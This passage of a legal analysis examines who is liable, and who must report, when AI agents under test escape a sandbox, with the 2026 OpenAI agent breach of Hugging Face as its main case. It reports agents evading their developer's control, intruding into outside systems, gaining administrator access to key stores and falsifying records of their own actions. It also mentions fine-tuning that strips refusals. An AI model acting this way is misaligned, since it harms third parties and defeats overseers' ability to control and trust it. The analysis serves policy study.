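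Section 3, which deals with impairing a computer, requires only recklessness about the impairment. It covers causing an act as well as doing it, which fits an operator that launched an agent. But the defendant must know at the time that the act is unauthorised. Because section 3 requires knowledge where the American statute requires intentional access, it might be somewhat easier in Britain to convict a firm that learned partway through a test that its agent was disrupting a stranger's system and kept the test going. The Act gives victims no right to sue, so it would not help a British F recover its money.

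The London law firm Mishcon de Reya subtitled its commentary on the breach, *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), "Harm Without Malicious Intent". Lack of malice is not a defence in either country. Both statutes can punish a well-meaning person who breaks into a system to prove it is insecure, provided they meant to get in.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The closest appeals ruling on AI agents is Amazon v. Perplexity, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself as an AI agent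 with a signal that Amazon could have used to block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The following March, a district judge who had indicated that it was a close call granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The appeals court cancelled the injunction in August and sent the case back. It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, so Amazon may still try to prove its case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

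The judges reasoned that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, they concluded that the user gained access to Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They added that they must resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Amazon's claim under California's hacking statute failed for the same reason. Although that statute also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access, the court still found that the relevant person was the user.

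This solution depends on a human user who had an Amazon account and wanted to shop. There was no such user in the Hugging Face breach. If an agent is a tool and no user is directing it, the firm that runs it is most naturally seen as the one using it, so the ruling may help a claimant prove access. The judges left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control its assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" itself. OpenAI had far more control over its test agents than Perplexity had over a shopper's browser.

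The ruling is more useful to the defendant on intent. If the agent is only a tool, its apparent determination to get into Hugging Face does not legally count as anyone's intent. The law firm Shumaker concludes from the opinion that a system's architecture could be critical in later cases, more so than the label "agentic AI". The court warned that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents and had not considered whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

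### California's case against OpenAI

California's claims against OpenAI avoid the question of who intended the access. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court. It refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and rejects the description of the systems as "rogue". The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI decided to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has had no chance to contest these allegations at trial.

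The unfair competition claim relies on a statute prohibiting unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, but failed to follow its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also claims that the danger this created is a public nuisance, which in California is roughly something that harms health or the free use of property and affects a considerable number of people at once. It argues that any service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk, and that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

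Much of the complaint is about events other than the July breach. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure may include incidents in which no agent entered an outsider's system. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the alleged incidents, which involve the software package distributor RubyGems, the German site DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. California also alleges that agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, and that some agents reached other organisations' employee records.

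California and OpenAI disagree about how open the company has been. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, describes "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also objects that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That objection might support an argument that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, but it would not rebut the allegation about misleading statements, and it could help the state show that the danger was well known.

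Other states have begun to investigate. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the breach, after joining a multi-state letter to the company earlier that month. The latest news in the California case is Bonta's account of the lawsuit in a 22 November newsletter, described in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News coverage to early December had not mentioned a formal answer from OpenAI or a ruling, though the court's docket may contain later filings.

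### What the penalty could come to

As Stanciuc reports, California wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, disgorgement (the surrender of gains made through wrongdoing) and penalties of $2,500 per violation. That sum is the statutory maximum, so a judge may set a lower one. Suppose a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and charged both of the named OpenAI companies separately:

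80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If the court instead treated the two companies as one business, the total would fall to $200,000. A court could also count something other than incidents, which would change the total far more.

| What the court counts as a violation | Number | One defendant | Two defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
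| Each action that Hugging Face reconstructed | about 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| Each user who saw a misleading statement (an invented number) | 100,000 | $250 million | $500 million |

The last method is the most likely to produce a large penalty, because the unfair competition claim is partly about what OpenAI told people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the trial judge counted individual communications as violations, and a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. Counting every action by every agent seems less likely to succeed, because the business practice at issue is how OpenAI ran its tests. A judge must also consider how serious, persistent and wilful the violations were and what the defendant can afford.

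For a company of OpenAI's size, an injunction could matter more than most of these sums. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the suit as an effort to make the company change its business practices. A court might order OpenAI to close particular routes to the internet, monitor every run or stop a test after certain alerts, and it could punish violations as contempt. The order would apply to future tests even if no one could put a dollar figure on past harm. It would be hard to draft, because a judge has to specify precautions clearly enough to enforce while the models and tests keep changing.

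### Applying these laws to the five-firm case

California could name defendants from a single corporate group, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, because OpenAI had controlled most of the layers itself. Before suing, the state did not have to determine how much the flaw in JFrog's software contributed to the incident, although OpenAI may raise that in its defence. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a claimant add parties whose role is discovered later.

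F's loss has no such obvious defendant. Under the hacking statute, C comes closest to having accessed F's computers, because it set the agent's goal and ran the agent on a rented machine, with no customer in between. But C did not intend the intrusion. A and B only supplied versions of a model, and D and E only supplied machines. B may have known that it had trained away refusals, C knew how many times the agent could retry, and D may have noticed odd traffic. A prosecutor could not combine this knowledge into a single guilty mind, because the reasoning in *Bank of New England* applies to employees of one company, not to five separate companies.

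The hacking statute also excludes civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. That rules out F's most natural complaint against A, B and E, and probably any complaint about flaws in D's isolation software.

Unfair competition law can apply to more of the firms, because each is responsible for its own business practices. The state could pursue C for telling customers that its agents ran in a sealed sandbox without ever checking, or D for advertising isolation it did not provide. It could pursue B for describing its model as safe after removing the refusals. A would be in a better position if it had published accurate warnings. The evidence for these claims would mostly be each firm's own statements and conduct, so C's missing logs would not necessarily prevent a case against D.

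The penalties would go to public funds, not to F, and would total at most $12,500 if a court counted the incident as one violation by each of the five firms. F could sue under the same law if it had lost money or property. But private claimants can get only injunctions and the return of what a defendant took from them, and F never paid the five firms anything.

Nuisance law might reach B, C or D without proof that any of them intended a break-in. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes they neither owned nor controlled, because they had helped create the hazard by promoting the paint for indoor use when they knew it was dangerous. Other courts have not gone as far. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not extend to making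 and selling a lawful product.

If courts followed the California approach, B could be more exposed than C. One intrusion into one company hardly affects a considerable number of people, so C has a good defence unless it ran its agent repeatedly after signs of trouble. B might have offered its model to thousands of users and advertised its lack of refusals. That would resemble the promotion of lead paint, though the state would still have to show that B knew of the danger and that the model contributed substantially to a public harm. If B had only adapted the model for C, the comparison with lead paint would be much weaker.

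D has the best defence of the three because it does not normally see what its customers run. But if D kept renting machines to a customer after receiving repeated reports that agents were attacking outsiders from that customer's account, the state could argue that D was knowingly helping to maintain the nuisance.

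## Working out who had a duty to secure the system and to report the failure

Hacking and nuisance laws apply once harm has occurred. A newer group of statutes puts duties on particular firms in advance. These firms must secure what they supply, explain how they manage its risks, and tell an authority when it fails. A regulator enforcing one of these statutes does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, but it must show that the statute applies to the firm and covers the event. Both can be hard to show after a containment failure.

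### What each law requires

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a firm that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's definitions. Illinois adopted a third law in July 2026, which adds a yearly independent audit of the largest developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

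European Union law covers more of the supply chain. The AI Act imposes duties on makers of models and AI systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act does so for manufacturers of hardware and software products. The NIS2 Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, covers larger organisations in important sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies. Where the maximum European penalty is given as both a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, the higher figure applies.

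| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers whose models are available in New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
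| EU AI Act, Article 55, since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, as above | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% for most provider duties |
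| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | A vulnerability under active exploitation, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | €15 million or 2.5% |
| NIS2, Article 23, through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident affecting their services | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month | At least €10 million or 2% for the most important organisations |

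The California fine applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the statute sets no penalty if they do not. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act, while the California agency that receives reports has no such broad power. New York might therefore be able to clarify a vague reporting trigger without new legislation.

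New York's reporting period may also start sooner. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the 72 hours can begin once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This would matter at a company like OpenAI, where for weeks several teams each knew part of what had happened. On 17 November, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

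Duties to secure a system are vaguer than duties to report. SB 53 sets no technical standard for a sandbox. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework on ten subjects, including the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. It penalises the developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can reduce its exposure to those penalties by promising less. The framework also concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer could follow it and still run a sandbox from which an agent could do $10 million of damage.

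In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, reduce its systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. NIS2 requires security measures proportionate to the risk. These duties mostly protect a system from intruders, whereas containment is meant to protect the outside world from the system. The Cyber Resilience Act will partly fill this gap from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must start limiting the harm their products do to the availability of other people's networks.

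### The California definition and the July breach

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is accessing, altering or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury. The agents took private code and used stolen credentials, but nothing published suggests that they took a frontier model's weights, and nobody was injured.

Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The July events match two of the ways the statute lists for such a risk to arise, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The statute also sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The July events fall far short of that. F's loss of $10 million would be 1% of the property damage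 threshold, and a fall in a victim's share price would not count towards it, because the statute excludes lost equity value.

The third kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so loss of control by itself is not reportable in California, even if it causes large financial losses.

Only the last kind requires no actual harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside any evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

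It was unclear at first whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the public could not yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's later findings strengthen the case for deception, since some agents falsified records of their own actions and, in METR's view, wanted their results to look legitimate. OpenAI could still argue that exploiting a software flaw is evasion, not deception, and that the falsified records were few and minor.

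The statute's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than some coverage suggests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But "this behavior" in the text refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and ExploitGym measured how well a model exploits software. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the July events arguably fell outside the exclusion. The exclusion also applies only to the deception clause. If a model escaped during a test and somebody died, the developer would have to report it whatever the test was for.

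Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that most gains in capability increase the possible consequences of an AI system's actions, and that an intrusion with limited losses and no injuries is far from mass harm. But SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and in July about 700 agents took part in an intrusion that involved both. Because the statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase, a developer could argue in good faith that the condition was met or that it was not.

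State officials decided that the breach did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). Snow spoke before METR had published its evidence of falsified records. The background paper for that hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty to report as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out the deception clause. The officials may be right, but these accounts don't show that anyone checked the later evidence against that clause.

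If the clause did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July, so California's 15-day deadline would be 4 August. New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force, would have required a report within 72 hours, by 23 July. If the disallowed internet access that staff saw around 26 May was itself reportable, the California deadline would have been about 10 June, a month before the break-in. A warning then could have been useful, but the case for a reportable incident was weakest at that point.

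Even a timely report might have given the state very little information. Under SB 53, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. Arnold and Llerena also find the definition circular. A developer has to report only if a model both deceived the developer and showed increased risk, but officials often need detailed information to decide whether either happened. They propose requiring developers to report loss of control and serious security failures before anyone is harmed, and giving agencies the power to demand details.

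OpenAI, which once opposed the statute, has moved closer to that view and asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Neither step changed the definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends the statute as a first step that lets companies design their own safeguards while the state checks their claims. But it also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which is a considerable reservation because the law's main purpose is to produce evidence.

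### How European law moves duties along the chain

The American state laws keep their duties on whoever trained the model, but European law can transfer a provider's duties to another firm. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must still supply the information and technical access that its successor needs, unless it had clearly ruled out a change to high-risk use.

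Suppose C had bought a general office agent from a software company and used it to screen job applicants, which is one of the Act's high-risk uses. C would become the provider, so it would take over the testing and documentation and have to report serious incidents under Article 73. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, so that the provider can get the information it needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

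Article 73 relies on the Act's high-risk classification. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and an agent that writes or tests software usually would not be. They also note that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 will probably have no practical effect before then.

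The duties on model providers already apply, but it is uncertain whether the July breach was a serious incident. Losing private code and rebuilding servers might amount to serious harm to property, but nobody has settled whether copying data is property damage. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which goes further than the statutory definition by requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption could cover OpenAI's internal research model, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product.

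Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a firm that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. Even a small change can transfer these duties. NIS2 leaves the duty with the organisation that provides the service, which must also manage security risks from its direct suppliers.

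Under the Cyber Resilience Act, JFrog would ordinarily be the manufacturer of Artifactory, because it is commercial software that customers install themselves. If the Act's reporting duty had existed in July, the notice that JFrog received on the 6th might have obliged it to warn the authorities by the 7th. However, the duty applies to actively exploited vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as those that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. OpenAI had not permitted its agents to break out, but it is doubtful whether a model pursuing a test score is a malicious actor. JFrog could argue that a customer's experiment had gone wrong and that no malicious actor was involved.

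### The one-third line for modified models

Article 25 applies to AI systems and does not settle when a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 supply a number. A downstream modifier should normally count as the provider of the modified model if the computing it adds exceeds one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the line is

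(3 × 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ 3 = 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

If the modifier of a systemic-risk model does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use one third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A modifier that exceeds the applicable threshold takes on a provider's duties, which for a systemic-risk model include those in Article 55.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not come close. A common approximation puts the cost of training at six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 12.5 trillion tokens therefore takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If B fine-tunes that model on 10 million tokens, it adds

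6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> = 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations,

which is about 400,000 times below the line. To reach it, B would have to train the model on more than 4 trillion tokens.

Yet changing a model's behaviour can take much less effort. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That was an older model, and developers have since worked on making refusals harder to remove. But Bollinger and colleagues report a large rise in compliance with unsafe prompts among modified open-weight models, which suggests that the problem persists.

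The Commission chose computing as its measure because a firm can calculate the figure before it starts work, and because the threshold spares thousands of small modifiers from duties designed for companies that train the largest models. The Commission also acknowledged that few modifications would currently cross the threshold. But the amount of computing a modifier used is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became.

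California's threshold can leave a different gap, in which a frontier model has no frontier developer. Under SB 53, the computing used for later fine-tuning counts along with the original training towards whether a model is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to qualify. Suppose A trained a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and B fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> makes the result a frontier model, but on the most natural reading neither firm is a frontier developer, because neither used that much itself. Counting A's computing as B's would close the gap, but it would also make anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model on a rented machine a frontier developer, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended.

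### Sharing compliance between developer and modifier

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose replacing the EU's purely numerical test with a hybrid one. Whether a modification counted as substantial would depend on a computing threshold combined with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that the change creates or makes worse. The ten-example case would then be hard to ignore, since removing refusals plainly adds risk. But the hybrid test would give B less certainty, because B could calculate its computing in advance but a regulator might later disagree with its judgement of the consequences.

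Their larger proposal is "federated compliance", in which the developer and the modifier each do the work they are best placed to do. The developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish its known risks. The modifier would then test its own version in the setting where people will use it. A shared database would record models and their modifications. Smaller firms could follow simpler procedures but would keep their liability.

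Both firms would use failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For B's model, one entry might be "agent continues after the task proves impossible". The severity depends on which tools C gives the agent, and B may not know this. Hacker and Holweg propose that compliance duties increase with the extent of the modification and the potential harm, so B would have a reason to ask C about the tools.

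The developer would also keep a copy of the base model so that investigators could run both versions if a modified model caused harm. If the base model behaved properly under standard test conditions, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modifier or to the setting. The developer would remain responsible in a narrow set of cases, such as failing to warn of known limitations.

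This works better for a harmful answer than for an escape. An agent may break out only after hundreds of attempts with particular tools, so standard tests of the base model would miss the tendency even if it came from A. Hacker and Holweg's ranking of modifications also places changes made only through prompts at the lowest level of customisation. That is sensible for a chatbot, but an agent's tools and number of retries can matter more than anything B did to the weights. To cover agents, their approach would need to treat the harness as a substantial contribution in its own right.

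### Who would have to report in the five-firm case

Suppose A trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, B added the small amount calculated above, and all the firms do business in both California and the EU. C uses the agent for software work, which is not high-risk.

| Firm | Must it report? | Would it know enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | EU: perhaps, under Article 55, if F's loss is serious harm to property. California and New York: no, because the model is below 10<sup>26</sup> | No. It cannot see what people do with copies of its model |
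| B, modifier | No | Only about its own fine-tuning |
| C, deployer | Probably not, unless it sells the agent as a product or belongs to a NIS2 sector | Yes, if it kept logs |
| D, cloud company | EU: yes, if the agent broke D's isolation and the incident was significant | About the virtual machine, but not the agent's task |
| E, hardware owner | EU: only if it provides a data-centre service and the incident affected that service | Very little |
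| F, victim | EU: if it belongs to a NIS2 sector, or if the agent took personal data | About the damage, but not its origin |

C has the most useful information and almost no duty to share it. D's duty to report depends on how the agent got out. If the agent crossed the boundary between virtual machines, D had a security incident of its own. If it left through an outgoing connection that C had failed to block, D's service worked as intended, and D may have nothing to report.

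A's duty is the least useful in practice. Even if A discovers the intrusion, it may not be the provider of the model that caused it, since the agent ran on B's version. B is not the provider either, because it is far below the one-third threshold. The guidelines leave it unclear whether A must report what B's version did, so the modified model may have no provider with a duty to report.

A larger model would change little under American law. If A had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would be a frontier developer, but a $10 million loss without injury would be reportable only under the deception clause. That clause requires deception against "the frontier developer", which would be A, but the agent evaded C's controls, so the clause would seem not to apply. In New York, the governor's signing memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption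 Debate* (2025), allows a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated firm has modified to describe the limits of its knowledge. That is fair to A, but it doesn't require B or C to supply the information A lacks.

None of these laws clearly requires any of the five firms to tell F. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users of their products, and NIS2 requires organisations to notify recipients of their services where appropriate, but F is neither a user nor a recipient. F itself could report the intrusion under SB 53, which lets members of the public submit reports. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

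If a few facts were different, there would be too many reports instead of too few. Suppose F is a large European hospital, and the agent escaped through a flaw in commercial software that D uses to separate its virtual machines. F and D would each have to warn a national authority within 24 hours. The software's maker might have to send a warning under the Cyber Resilience Act, and A might have to inform the EU's AI Office. If the agent copied patients' records, F would also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. Four firms could therefore send as many as five reports, but none of them could supply C's prompt or logs. The authorities might not realise at first that the reports described the same event.

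*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that US states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials connect reports that developers have filed, but it could not give them a report that C was never required to write.

### Developer or operator

One argument for placing duties on the developer is that only a few companies can train the largest models, so a regulator can easily identify them, and they have the money and expertise to comply. A developer that learns of a fault in a model can sometimes correct it for every customer at once. The California legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although it acknowledged in SB 53 that their models might later pose catastrophic risks.

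Arnold and Llerena add that developers will usually be the first to use their own strongest models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. A duty on developers therefore covers models that outside deployers don't yet have. Such a duty suits the July breach well because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator.

The argument for placing these duties on the operator is that whoever runs the agent can see its tool calls, change its permissions and stop it. Reed and colleagues cite the principle that a firm can fairly be held accountable only if it knows about a risk and can control it at the same time. The developer of an open-weight model has neither that knowledge nor that control once somebody else is running a copy. A rule based on training cost would also miss an agent built from a cheaper model and a very capable harness.

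Operators are imperfect reporters because there are many of them, some are too small to recognise an escape, and reporting one may amount to admitting their own carelessness. Reed and colleagues also warn that placing the whole burden on any one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. For example, C could report that the agent had left the sandbox, but could not say whether B's fine-tuning had made this more likely.

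The case for having the operator report first is nevertheless stronger, because a developer cannot report what it has no means of discovering. Once notified, the developer could have a duty to investigate the model and warn its other users. The AI Act already requires part of this for high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If C's agent were high-risk, these duties would give both A and F a much better chance of learning what had happened. But C uses the agent for software work, so the duties do not apply, and C could lawfully delete the logs the next day unless it already expected a lawsuit.

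## Bringing a damages claim against one firm in the chain

The fines and reports in the laws above would not repay F. To recover its $10 million, F has to sue one or more of the five firms for damages. American policy increasingly relies on such claims. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to use lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say American law may not cover rogue agents.

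F must pick a defendant and a legal theory. It must prove that the defendant was at fault or supplied a defective product, and that this caused the intrusion. It must also show that the law compensates the kind of loss F suffered, a requirement that could defeat its claim even if C was plainly careless.

### Choosing a defendant

Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* regard the company that created an agent as the most obvious target, though a victim may also be able to sue the company that deployed it. In the five-firm case, A, B and C all helped create the agent. F should probably start with C, which ran the agent and holds any logs. An American court can order C to hand over those logs and its contracts with the other firms, and F can then add more defendants. At first, F needs only enough facts to make its claim plausible. D's records naming C as the customer might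 be enough.

If C has little money, F will be tempted to sue A first. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, lends this some support in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. She thinks frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. Her view applies better to a laboratory that runs its model on its own computers than to A, which lost control of its model by releasing it.

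Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue over the OpenAI breach, so the best-documented case may never lead to a ruling on what an operator owes its victim.

### Negligence while norms are forming

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts treat the breach of a safety statute or an industry custom as strong evidence of negligence. Neither helps F much yet, because most AI safety statutes do not bind C and the customs for containing agents are still developing.

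Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that a claimant would probably have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms are emerging. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security. But Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, argues that it would be premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are so new. The law professor Gabriel Weil disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

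A court can find a firm negligent for omitting a precaution even if most of its industry omits it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply them. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the same court suggested a rough test, under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

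Anthropic's records give a starting figure for the probability, six intrusions in 141,006 runs. If each intrusion cost its victim $10 million, the expected loss per run would be

(6 ÷ 141,006) × $10 million ≈ $426.

Over 5,000 runs, the expected loss comes to about $2.1 million. If C could have removed most of this risk by spending $50,000 to check that its sandbox had no route to the internet, not doing so looks negligent. The figures are uncertain, because Anthropic's rate comes from tests in a faulty environment and two of the victims it reached had not noticed the intrusion. But the check would be worth its cost even if the expected loss were twenty times smaller.

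The same comparison is much harder to make against A. A could have tested its model for longer but might still have missed a tendency that appears only with C's tools. Its one certain precaution was to keep the weights private, and the losses from doing so would include every lawful use people have made of the model.

F may also have to prove carelessness without C's logs. Lior argues that courts need not always "pierce the black box". If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, she says, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Similarly, an agent's presence inside a stranger's servers is evidence that somebody failed to contain it, but it does not show who was responsible for that failure.

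California's Supreme Court faced that difficulty in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the staff had hurt him. The court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of him, so each had to explain what had happened. F could ask a court to treat C and D the same way, because together they were responsible for the sandbox. Including A would be a bigger step, since A may never have heard of C. Courts have mostly limited the rule to medical cases and ones like them.

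### What each firm could have foreseen

To meet the foreseeability requirement, F could rely on Lior's argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even when nobody could have predicted a particular one. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that this argument helps establish a duty of care but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

Earlier incidents make F's task easier. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a weakness in the test environment. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed real intrusions by agents being tested. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

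A court would ask what each firm could have foreseen when it acted. For A, that is when it released the weights, and for C, when it ran the agent. If A released its model in 2024 and C ran the agent in autumn 2026, the July disclosures would count against C but not A.

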